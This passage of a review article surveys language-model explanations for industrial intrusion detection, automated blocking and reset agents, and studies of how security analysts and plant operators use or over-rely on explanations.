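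A language model, GPT-5-mini, then turns these ranges into short sentences about how the sensor should behave. Software also measures how much each actuator affects each sensor and leaves unrelated actuators out of the prompt. When a live window doesn't fit the normal ranges, the model is called again to compare the window with the stored sentences and name the actuators whose rules the window contradicts most.

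The detector had the highest F1 of the methods compared on SWaT, at 89%. Its recall was lower on the other two datasets, at 43% on WADI and 62% on HAI. Woo and colleagues attribute this to actuators with wide ranges, which split the training data into too many small groups.

The evidence for the explanations comes from a single SWaT attack, in which the intruder forced an inlet valve open and the tank overflowed. The model described the water level as abnormal, rising and unstable, and named the valve and a pump as possible causes. The valve was correct. This is one success that the researchers picked as an illustration, so it is weak evidence of how often the model would be right across all the attacks.

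When the detector in this design reaches a clear verdict, the language model can only explain it. But if the plant is in a combination of actuator states that is new to the software, and no related rule clearly fits, the language model itself classifies the window as normal or abnormal. A mistake in its reasoning would then cause a false alarm or a missed attack.

In *Detect First, Explain Later* (Kampourakis, Gkioulos and Katsikas, 2026), engineers rather than the language model write the rules, for example that opening a valve should increase the flow. Software then measures how badly and for how long the readings break them. The language model has to cite the identifier of each rule it uses, so an operator can look the rule up. Writing rules takes expert work, though the team argues that one written for a valve and a tank can serve every similar pair in the plant. On the HAI dataset, the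 detector raised four false alarms, compared with 328 for a standard statistical method.

### A fluent account of the wrong cause

The main risk with all these systems is that they will convincingly describe something the detector got wrong or never found. A paragraph that names the wrong sensor and gives a cause, consequences and recommended steps is easier to mistake for a finished diagnosis than a ranked list with that sensor at the top, which at least looks like a list of candidates.

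*AXIS* (Dutta, 2025), a master's dissertation at the University of Glasgow, shows how a wrong attribution can produce a wrong explanation. The system takes the top-ranked component from the combined attribution method described earlier, retrieves documents about it from a collection of 230, and has GPT-4o-mini write the explanation. In one SWaT attack, the intruder manipulated two chemical sensors to cause overdosing, but the attribution ranked a third sensor first. AXIS reported a minor disturbance in the water's conductivity and missed the attack. Retrieval didn't prevent the error because it supplied accurate documents about the wrong sensor.

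When Dutta then gave the model the top three components, which included both targets, it identified the large changes in those two sensors and put less emphasis on the conductivity. Passing on several candidates seems sensible, but this result comes from one attack, and attribution methods often rank the target below the top three.

#### Separating the decision from the wording

Klymenko (2026), in *Explaining Process, Instrument and Data-Path Causes in Plain Language*, tested a stricter arrangement. Conventional detectors decide whether an odd reading comes from the process, from a faulty instrument or from corruption on the way to the screen, or they leave the cause undetermined. A language model running on the plant's own hardware writes two or three sentences about that decision. Software shows them to the operator only if they pass six checks:

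1. The reply has the required format.
2. It states the cause that the detectors chose.
3. Every number in it appears in the evidence.
4. The next step it recommends belongs to that cause.
5. No sentence asserts a different cause.
6. It has at most 80 words.

If a text fails or the model returns no output, the operator gets a fixed template instead. Across 260 simulated incidents and five set-ups, 1,296 of 1,300 texts passed.

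The detectors chose the wrong cause in 26 of the incidents, and every accepted text about those incidents repeated the error. Klymenko also rated 50 accepted texts by hand and judged four unfaithful, including three that described growing noise as a bias. Two texts in the sample said a sensor had been stuck for 40 seconds, but that was the delay between the first trigger and the detectors' decision.

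The language models were worse than the detectors at choosing the cause. Given the same evidence but not the detectors' verdict, they were right in 47% to 59% of incidents, against 90% for the detectors. The model that corrected the most detector errors fixed nine of the 26 but disagreed with 89 of the 234 correct decisions. This is a good reason to leave the decision to the detectors, at least with models this small (3 to 32 billion parameters). However, the incidents were synthetic, and none of the possible causes was an attack as such.

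#### What each check can catch

| Check | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Compare quoted tokens and numbers with the input | Invented evidence | A real number with the wrong meaning |
| Compare the stated cause with the detector's | A cause the detector never found | A wrong cause that the detector chose |
| Remove the quoted input and score again | Evidence the verdict didn't depend on | A wrong verdict that did depend on it |
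| Compare the account with plant records or an inspection | A wrong cause, if the records cover it | Anything the records leave out |

The first three need only software, and they test whether the text matches the detector. Only the last tests whether it matches the plant.

Rescoring also has to use the model that raised the alarm. In the Modbus study, GPT-4o gave both the verdict and the explanation, so rerunning GPT-4o was a fair test. In AXIS, an autoencoder raises the alarm and the language model only writes about it. Deleting a sensor from the prompt would change the text but show nothing about the autoencoder. A useful test would replace the suspect sensor's readings with normal ones and run the autoencoder again. If the anomaly score stayed high, the software could withhold the explanation about conductivity. If the score fell, the autoencoder had reacted to that sensor, and the misleading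 text would pass the test.

Some systems also filter out text that contradicts physics. *Systematic Integration of Digital Twins and Constrained LLMs* (2026) reports no physically implausible attack paths in the output after such a filter. This result doesn't show how many implausible paths the language models wrote before filtering, or whether the paths that passed the filter were true.

### From an explanation to a blocking rule

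In *XNIDS* (2023), Wei, Li and colleagues showed how software could turn an explanation into a firewall rule. Their system, xNIDS, works with deep-learning detectors for general computer networks. It first finds how much of the recent traffic mattered by feeding the detector different lengths of history until a short one gives nearly the same score. It then scores the features much as LIME does, but it groups related features, such as TCP and the TCP flags, and gives more weight to recent packets.

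xNIDS then decides how much to block. In one example, the most common address accounts for 12 packets, while the most common protocol and the most common port each account for nine. The address has the highest count, so one computer is probably responsible. If a protocol or port had the highest count, xNIDS would assume that several computers were involved. The important features include only one protocol, so by default xNIDS would block a single flow from the computer. If they included several protocols, it would block the whole computer. In this example, however, the block strategy is set to "aggressive", which widens the rule to all traffic from the computer.

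Operators can also choose a narrower setting and list critical services that no rule may touch, and each rule can expire after a set time. Blocking only individual flows stopped 74% of malicious traffic and 0.3% of harmless traffic on average. Blocking at the scope that xNIDS chose stopped 96% and 1.5%. Blocking whole computers stopped 97% of malicious traffic, but it also stopped much more harmless traffic than the other two settings, since an infected computer may still be doing its normal work. After the team used the explanations to find and reduce the detectors' errors, both narrower settings blocked less than 0.04% of harmless traffic.

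Most explanations took under 0.6 seconds, and writing a rule took about 0.025 seconds more. A rule produced this quickly could interrupt many attacks, but no one would have time to review it before it was applied.

*IDSForge* (2026) removes the need for a separate explanation. It trains a neural network to draw explicit boundaries around harmless traffic and compiles them into plain-text rules for Suricata, a widely used network monitoring program. Because the rules are the detector, they can't misrepresent it, and operators can edit or withdraw a rule without retraining. When operators confirm too many false alarms, the system generates a new model and new rules. The design is promising for industrial plants, but it was built for web traffic.

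#### Why blocking is riskier in a plant

Wei and colleagues tested their rules on general network data, where blocking 1.5% of harmless traffic might mean some pages fail to load. In a plant with 70 equally busy connections, 1.5% could be all the traffic between the controller and one relay. One of their sample rules lasts 600 seconds. If it blocked that connection and the controller polled the relay every ten seconds, the operator would miss 60 readings in a row, possibly during the attack.

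When an explanation points to a side effect of an attack, it is more dangerous if software acts on it. In the substation testbed, the automation controller looked abnormal only because the relays had sent it alarms. A rule blocking it would have cut the operator off from the relays and left the intruder connected. An intruder could cause this deliberately by sending suspicious packets with the controller's address.

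Protecting the controller with a list of exceptions would prevent that, but it would also protect an intruder who had taken over the controller. xNIDS can't easily block writes while allowing reads, because its rules describe traffic by features such as addresses, ports and flags, and Modbus reads and writes normally use the same port. A firewall that inspects function codes could block a laptop's write commands and still let it read measurements. This response would be much safer, provided that the traffic isn't encrypted and the explanation has identified the right laptop.

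### An agent that resets equipment

Le and Stadler (2026) acknowledge in *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems* that guidelines for OT security leave the response to an intrusion largely to people. They nevertheless trained a software agent at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm to respond on its own. The agent protects an emulated network with two operator displays, an engineering workstation, and two PLCs that each control a water tank.

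Every 30 seconds, the agent receives six packet counts: one for traffic between the parts of the network, one for each of the three supervisory computers, and one for each PLC. It can then do nothing, reset one computer, reset one tank's process, or reset everything. A reset restarts the equipment and changes its address and login details, which shuts the intruder out but can interrupt the process.

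#### How it decides

Packet counts don't directly show how far an intruder has got, so the best version of the agent keeps 500 guesses about the state of the network and updates them after each period. If the intruder controls the workstation in 300 of those guesses, the agent puts the probability of that at 60%.

It learns to keep the total penalty low. Each period, a computer adds 1.5 to the penalty once the intruder has broken in, or 3.5 once the intruder has also learned how that computer controls the PLCs. A tampered tank adds 10. Resetting a computer adds 2 and resetting a tank's process adds 3, so resetting all three computers and both tanks adds 12.

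These numbers determine how readily software interrupts the plant. Le and Stadler compared the agent with a simple strategy that resets a component when its expected cost exceeds a threshold based on the cost of a reset. If the threshold for a tank is 3, a 32% probability of tampering is enough to trigger a reset (0.32 × 10 = 3.2), even though the process being interrupted is probably healthy. The learned agent also takes future periods into account, but it uses the same costs, in which stopping the whole plant is only slightly worse than 30 seconds with one tampered tank. A real operator might put the cost of a full stop far higher.

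#### Training and tests

To learn how attacks affect the packet counts, the researchers recorded 40,000 periods, or about 14 days, while attacking their own network. Measuring the traffic for every combination of network state and response would have taken about 100 million periods, so they assumed the counts depend only on what the attacker is doing at the time. They then trained the agent for about an hour in a faster simulation.

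They tested it in the emulated network against three kinds of attacker: one that headed straight for the tanks, one that explored first and one that avoided recently reset equipment. Each test had 20 runs of 50 minutes. The best agent's costs came close to those of an agent that had access to the true state of the network and the attacker's actions. In the simulation, the best agent also did better than the threshold strategy. Agents that worked directly from recent packet counts did worse, and giving them counts from four periods instead of one didn't help.

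#### What the tests leave open

Every test included an attacker, so the results don't show how often the agent would reset healthy equipment during an ordinary month, which is the first figure a plant would need. With a decision every 30 seconds, even one mistaken reset per 1,000 decisions would mean about three a day.

In *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure*, a news report on the work, Pogorelec (2026) points out that the agent updates its guesses with a model of how the attacker behaves. A real plant would not have that model. Le and Stadler also did not study other networks or kinds of attack, and they left operational safety and a test on an industrial testbed to future work.

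Pogorelec sees a more modest use for the research, in which a display shows the estimated probability that an intruder controls each computer and leaves the reset to a person. This needs no agent, and "60% likely that someone has taken over the engineering workstation" is easier to act on than six packet counts. The percentage would still depend on assumptions about the attacker, so it could be badly wrong for an unfamiliar attack.

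### Commercial assistants

Vendors are selling language-model assistants for the same work. Dragos, an American OT security company, released EmberAI in June 2026 as part of its monitoring platform. The company says analysts can ask EmberAI questions in plain language, and it answers by combining information on the plant's devices, their vulnerabilities, network activity and known attackers. It also helps sort alerts, links them to threat groups and drafts incident summaries.

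The company says every recommendation is open to inspection, customers' data stays in their own environment, and the analyst makes the final decision. Those are sensible choices for a plant, and linking alerts to a record of devices would meet one of the needs ICS security experts described. The announcement gives no figures for how often EmberAI's answers are correct and describes no test comparing them with what the underlying detector found.

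## Whether explanations help people respond

No published experiment appears to have tested explanations directly by giving ICS operators the same network alerts with and without explanations and recording how they responded. The available evidence comes from people in related jobs, from other kinds of alerts, and from people's opinions of explanations they did not have to act on.

Lamberts and colleagues call research on what happens after an alert "critically underrepresented" and attribute this partly to industrial operators' secrecy. Even researchers who aim to help analysts may not test whether they do. Dhanuka and Rastogi promise in their title to enhance analysts' trust, but they measured how well their explanations preserved the detector's decisions and how long the explanations took to compute.

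Researchers could adapt the design of a simulator experiment on plant failures. In *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024), participants monitored a simulated formaldehyde plant. One group had alarms and on-screen procedures. The other group also had an AI suggestion box, which gave a short version of the procedure to follow and, before the alarm, the root cause of a predicted failure. Because the box combined an early warning, a cause and instructions, a difference between the groups would not show whether the cause itself had helped. To test that, both groups would need the same warning and instructions, with only one group shown the cause.

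Studies have measured liking, trust, accuracy and speed, but none of those below measured whether anyone took the right action on a piece of equipment. An operator might like and trust an explanation that correctly identifies a laptop changing a relay's settings, and quickly recognise the alert as an attack, but still take the relay out of service instead of blocking the laptop.

### How many components to list

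Fung and colleagues tested attribution methods and also surveyed seven people who work with industrial control systems. Most had security roles, and one supervised operators of unmanned vehicles. All seven had experience with rule-based anomaly detection, and four had used machine-learning detectors.

The respondents saw a sample output for an attack on SWaT. The output listed sensors and actuators with their values and attribution scores, starting with the highest score. Fung and colleagues varied the length of the list and its error rate, meaning how often such a list would omit the manipulated component. Respondents rated how useful each version would be during an attack, from 1 (not at all useful) to 5 (extremely useful). The table gives the average ratings, with the error rates in brackets.

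| Components listed | High error rate | Medium error rate | Low error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.29 (70%) | 2.00 (40%) | 2.86 (20%) |
| 5 | 1.57 (50%) | 2.57 (30%) | 4.14 (10%) |
| 10 | 1.57 (40%) | 2.86 (20%) | 4.29 (5%) |
| 20 | 2.14 (30%) | 3.14 (10%) | 4.43 (5%) |

A list of all 34 components in that version of the data, which could not omit anything, scored only 2.43.

The medium error rates are the most relevant because they are roughly those of the team's best combination of attribution methods. At those rates, only the list of 20 reached "moderately useful". The high rates are roughly those of error ranking at the moment of the alarm, and no list scored well at them.

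A longer list is more likely to include the manipulated component, but it takes more work to check. At medium error rates, a list of ten components would omit it in 20 of 100 attacks. Extending the list to 20 components would include it in ten of those. If staff start at the top and stop when they find the manipulated component, they would make up to 200 extra checks, or up to 20 for each additional success. That might be worthwhile if a check means looking at a trend on a screen, but not if it means sending someone across the site.

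Respondents also seemed to dislike length in itself. With an error rate of 10%, a list of five components scored 4.14 and a list of 20 scored 3.14. The way the survey presented the choices may partly explain this difference, because 10% was the lowest error rate for five components but the middle one for 20. The low score for the full list is also a little odd, since the list was in order of attribution score and a reader could have stopped after the first ten. Software could show ten components and reveal the rest on request, which might satisfy both the respondents who wanted more information and the one who worried about having too much to investigate.

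Only seven people gave ratings, so the difference between the averages of 2.86 and 3.14 comes from a total of two points. The outputs were also hypothetical, so the ratings show what respondents expected to find useful. Several described how they would use a list, for example to choose follow-up tests or to consult a runbook (written instructions for known problems). Two warned that operators and organisations would be unlikely to trust a model with a high error rate.

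### What power-plant operators liked

In *XAI for Anomaly Analysis by Power Plant Operators*, Dix, Koltermann and colleagues consulted people who run a physical process. The study used process data on plant disturbances, such as a clogged coal mill, so it provides little evidence about attacks or network traffic.

The team built a dashboard for a 900-megawatt unit of the Boxberg power plant in Germany. An autoencoder detects anomalies, and the dashboard explains them in five ways:

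| Kind of explanation | What the operator sees |
|---|---|
| Similar cases | Past anomalies with a similar pattern of errors |
| Signal contributions | A chart of how much each signal contributed to the anomaly |
| Expected behaviour | A signal's actual trend next to the trend the model expected |
| Context | Alarms that occurred during the anomaly |
| Text | A short summary produced from a template |

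In September 2023, the researchers presented the dashboard at the operators' training centre and then interviewed five operators for about 15 minutes each. Their experience ranged from a few months to 40 years. Some worked in the control room, while others inspected and repaired equipment in the plant. The operators rated each element from 0 (not helpful at all) to 4 (absolutely helpful). They did not rate the text summary because the team added it afterwards, in response to a suggestion.

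The chart of signal contributions received the highest rating. Operators said it would help them decide where to send a colleague to find and fix the problem, which is the purpose of localisation. They also liked the comparison of actual and expected trends, and the list of related alarms. The control system already displayed every alarm, but operators had to search for the relevant ones. So part of the dashboard's appeal was that it gathered existing information in one place, which does not always require explaining the model.

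One suggestion, similar to the ICS security experts' complaint about IP addresses, concerned the chart's sensor labels. These were standard equipment codes, which experienced operators can read but a new field operator may not understand. The team added a function that decodes them.

All five operators agreed that the AI should only alert them and never intervene, because they wanted to judge first whether an anomaly was real. They were more worried about a feature that let them confirm or reject anomalies so that developers could retrain the detector. A colleague who rejected everything could train the detector to hide real problems, and different operators might attach contradictory notes to the same anomaly.

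These ratings measure how much the operators liked the dashboard, which nobody used to diagnose a disturbance in the running plant. Its developers also conducted the interviews, which may have encouraged polite answers. The favourite chart adds up each signal's reconstruction errors, so it is a form of error ranking. In Fung and colleagues' tests on other plants, error ranking often failed to put the right component first. A demonstration could not have shown the operators how often the chart would lead someone to the wrong machine.

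### Showing less to beginners

Two experiments measured how well people judged security alerts, though neither involved industrial networks. In *ContextBuddy*, Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025) tested an assistant that selects the most relevant traffic features for each alert. It learned which features to select from simulated analysts, because records of real investigations are scarce.

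Of the 13 participants, 12 had never used an intrusion detection system, although 10 had some technical knowledge of networks. They classified four alerts in each of three conditions, choosing from six kinds of traffic, two of them harmless. Depending on the condition, they saw all the features, only the features ContextBuddy selected, or that selection with the option to change it.

| Measure | All features | ContextBuddy's selection | Selection they could change |
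|---|---|---|---|
| Correct classifications | 65.4% | 86.5% | 65.4% |
| Time per alert | 187 seconds | 142 seconds | 183 seconds |
| Confidence in own answers | 79.9% | 84.6% | 79.6% |
| Trust in the explanations | 5.23 | 4.95 | 4.94 |
| Mental effort | 3.53 | 3.36 | 3.88 |

Participants were more accurate and about a quarter faster with ContextBuddy's selection than with the baseline. But the baseline also included SHAP explanations, which participants reported using heavily (4.06 out of 5). The experiment therefore compares a short explanation with a long one and cannot show whether either is better than none.

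The increase in accuracy amounts to 11 more correct answers out of 52, seven of them on false alarms. None of the 13 participants recognised the false alarm when they saw all the features, but seven did when they saw the selection. This is encouraging for control rooms, where false alarms may greatly outnumber attacks, but each participant saw only one false alarm per condition.

Participants gave the explanations a slightly higher trust score in the baseline condition, even though they made more mistakes there. The difference in trust is small and may be due to chance, but a designer who measured only trust would have had no reason to prefer the shorter display.

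The option to change the selection removed the benefit. This condition always came last, so tiredness may have contributed, and Singh and colleagues suspect that changing the selection requires more expertise. Participants said it was like having two versions of the assistant, one with all the features and one with the selection. The two agreed in easy cases but could suggest different answers in difficult ones. Participants correctly classified 61.5% of the attacks that the AI had missed, compared with 84.6% in the baseline condition.

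The participants' task was also narrower than an operator's. Singh and colleagues removed IP addresses from the data so the model could not learn to recognise particular machines. Participants classified the traffic but did not decide which device to investigate or how to respond.

### Four ways to explain the same alert

*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) compared four ways of presenting an AI assistant's recommendation. Twelve security analysts and 12 graduate students with a background in IT security each classified 16 simulated alerts, four in each style, as real threats, harmless anomalies or false positives.

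A confidence display used bars and colours to show the AI's estimate of how likely its answer was to be correct. A written rationale gave the observation, reasoning and conclusion in two or three sentences. A counterfactual showed what would have changed the recommendation, such as a source address that was not on a list of known threats, and sometimes included sliders for trying other values. The hybrid showed a confidence bar first and more detail on request.

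| Measure | Confidence | Written rationale | Counterfactual | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 65% | 71% | 78% | 82% |
| Time per alert | 18.4 seconds | 16.7 seconds | 21.2 seconds | 19.1 seconds |
| Workload (0–100) | 37.5 | 42.1 | 58.3 | 49.6 |
| Trust score (0–100) | 54.2 | 62.7 | 71.4 | 77.9 |
| Decisions changed after reading | 12% | 18% | 19% | 23% |

Participants responded fastest with the written rationale, but less accurately than with the counterfactual or the hybrid. Accuracy was about the same with those two, but the counterfactual took the most effort, probably because participants had to work through conditions and sliders. These differences could matter in a control room, where someone may have to run the process while reading the explanation.

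Like the ContextBuddy study, this one had no condition without explanations, so even the hybrid's 82% is not evidence that explaining an alert helps. Participants also spent only about 20 seconds judging each simulated alert, while the ICS security experts expected a decision about an imminent danger to take hours. A display that helps with quick judgements may not help with a long investigation.

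Rajhans calls the trust score "trust calibration", but it comes from a questionnaire about how much people trust the system. Well-calibrated trust means relying on the AI when it is right and doubting it when it is wrong. Measuring this requires comparing people's decisions on correct and incorrect recommendations, which Rajhans does not report separately. The share of changed decisions has a similar problem, because it includes any changes from a right answer to a wrong one.

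Counterfactual explanations also help only if they are true, and most of the changes that GPT-4o proposed for reversing its verdict on Modbus messages did not reverse it.

### What practitioners expect and what they use

In interviews, security staff are mostly positive about explanations. For *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*, Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners, including analysts, team leaders, developers and researchers, between November 2021 and September 2022. The interviews covered security operations in general, not industrial plants.

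The interviewers described four kinds of explanation to 18 practitioners and asked whether each would help. Sixteen initially thought similar past examples would help, and 16 said the same of a history of the suspicious object. Fifteen were positive about highlighted features and 14 about a confidence value. Two thought none of the four would be enough.

Ten of the practitioners wanted explanations to help them check whether the model was right, and nine wanted help understanding the security event itself. A confidence value can help staff check the model, for example by helping them choose which alerts to investigate by hand, but nobody said it would help them understand an attack. For that, practitioners wanted context, such as who might be attacking and what damage to expect. One also asked for immediate next steps, such as which addresses or ports to block, but acknowledged that specific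 advice is riskier than a general explanation.

Mink and colleagues also found that most practitioners cared more about whether a tool classified events correctly than whether it explained its decisions, and considered false positives an overwhelming problem. A lack of explanations was not the main obstacle to using machine learning. Even with readable rules, complex ones could be hard to follow, especially for analysts who had not written them.

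#### A tool that analysts rarely opened

In *Explainable AI in Cybersecurity Operations*, Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States recorded what analysts did in their daily work. They added explanations to a classifier that looks for malware in files. A chart based on SHAP showed the ten features that contributed most to each verdict. The chart replaced an existing explanation display, so the study also compared two kinds of explanation.

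The 11 analysts took turns handling incidents. Software logged their activity for 36 days before the change and 43 days after it. In that time, the classifier triggered 2,834 alerts, of which analysts escalated 17 for further investigation. They had opened the old explanation in two of nine escalated cases and the new one in two of eight. The researchers found no improvement in decisions. Cases with an opened explanation stayed open for an average of 85 minutes before the change and 724 minutes after it, but each average covers only two cases, and one of the later two stayed open for almost a day. Only one analyst answered the survey about trust and satisfaction.

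The reason was partly practical, since the chart was in a separate program from the one where analysts recorded their conclusions, and some analysts had missed the training session. But Nyre-Yu and colleagues also concluded that they had misunderstood the analysts' job. Analysts had several sources of evidence, including the suspicious file itself, and checking the reasoning of one detector among many was an inefficient way to reach a decision. The analysts already seemed to trust the classifier, and they agreed with 15 of its 16 definite verdicts in the escalated cases.

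Explanations may still be useful despite this result. The researchers analysed only the escalated alerts, and analysts may have used explanations more often to dismiss the others. An analyst can examine a suspicious file directly, but an industrial operator given only a time and a score doesn't know where to look. Naming a device could therefore be more useful in a plant than ranking a file's features was at Sandia.

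The people who maintain the classifier were more interested. In interviews, three of them described looking for wrong predictions and deciding which cases to add to the training data. All three said the chart lacked a measure of the model's confidence. Explanations might be similarly useful for adjusting a plant's detector, which is part of the work of the practitioners Fung and colleagues interviewed in 2025.

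#### When two explanations disagree

Using more than one explanation method can leave users more confused. In *More Questions than Answers?*, Suh, Li and colleagues (2024) used both SHAP and LIME to highlight the words that influenced a classifier of computer code, hoping that two methods would give a more robust explanation. But SHAP sometimes marked a word as strong support for the classifier's decision while LIME marked the same word as strong evidence against it, which confused security analysts and other prospective users. The paper reports early impressions from demonstrations, not a formal evaluation.

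The highlights were still useful to the people developing the tool. One user asked whether the model should rely on common programming words such as "def" and "print". But users confused the explanation with the model, and some expected SHAP and LIME to correct the classifier's mistakes by themselves.

Seeing all seven sets of scores from Mathuros and colleagues' water-plant system would probably confuse operators in the same way. Combining the scores into one ranking would make them easier to read, but it would hide the disagreement between the sets, which may be a sign that the ranking is unreliable.

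### Relying on a wrong answer

An explanation can also make a wrong answer more convincing. In 2021 Gagan Bansal and colleagues reported experiments in which people judged reviews or answered questions from a law-school admission test with an AI's help. Explanations made participants more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

Evidence from security is weaker but similar. Before its deployment, Sandia tested explanations on a broader group than security analysts. Nyre-Yu and colleagues report that participants often agreed with the AI regardless of what the explanation showed. The number of features shown had no significant effect on whether they agreed, although the ICS practitioners in the survey had strong preferences about list length. In the comparison of four styles, Rajhans reports that novices tended to over-trust the written rationales, sometimes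 accepting them uncritically, but gives no figures for how often.

Average accuracy can hide the problem. In an invented example, an AI names the right device for 90 of 100 alerts. Staff who reject its answer always find the right device if the AI was wrong, but never if it was right.

| Outcome | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers that staff accept | 72 of 90 | 81 of 90 |
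| Wrong answers that staff accept | 4 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Alerts that staff get right | 78 | 83 |

Explanations improve overall accuracy from 78% to 83%, but staff accept twice as many wrong answers. If staff act on those answers, the additional mistakes could do more harm than the gain in accuracy prevents. To measure this, a study would need to include wrong explanations on purpose and report the results for them separately.

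Better displays may reduce over-reliance. In the ContextBuddy study, Singh and colleagues showed participants evidence for and against each kind of traffic but did not recommend an answer, so that participants had to weigh the evidence themselves. Rajhans suggests stating the model's blind spots, for example that its training data did not include this type of device. A practitioner interviewed by Mink and colleagues wanted users to acknowledge that the machine can be wrong and to see any inconsistencies in its evidence. These proposals are sensible, but none of the three studies compared the same display with and without such safeguards.

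Researchers outside security have tested a stronger measure called a cognitive forcing function, which makes people think before they accept an AI's answer, for instance by asking for their own decision first or by delaying the recommendation. In a 2021 experiment with 199 participants, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos found that such measures reduced over-reliance compared with simply showing explanations. Singh and colleagues caution that they can lead experienced analysts, who may already distrust AI, to ignore good advice. In a control room, a delay would also take time that the operator may not have.

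Training is the other common proposal, but there is less evidence for it. Singh and colleagues gave all their participants a 30-minute introduction that covered how to interpret the explanations, so nobody can tell how much it helped. The training session at Sandia taught analysts to find and operate the tool, not to recognise a wrong explanation. A plant could train staff to do that using old alerts whose causes it knows, including some where the explanation names a device that was only reacting to the problem.

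Asking operators which display they prefer may not identify the safest one. In the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most.
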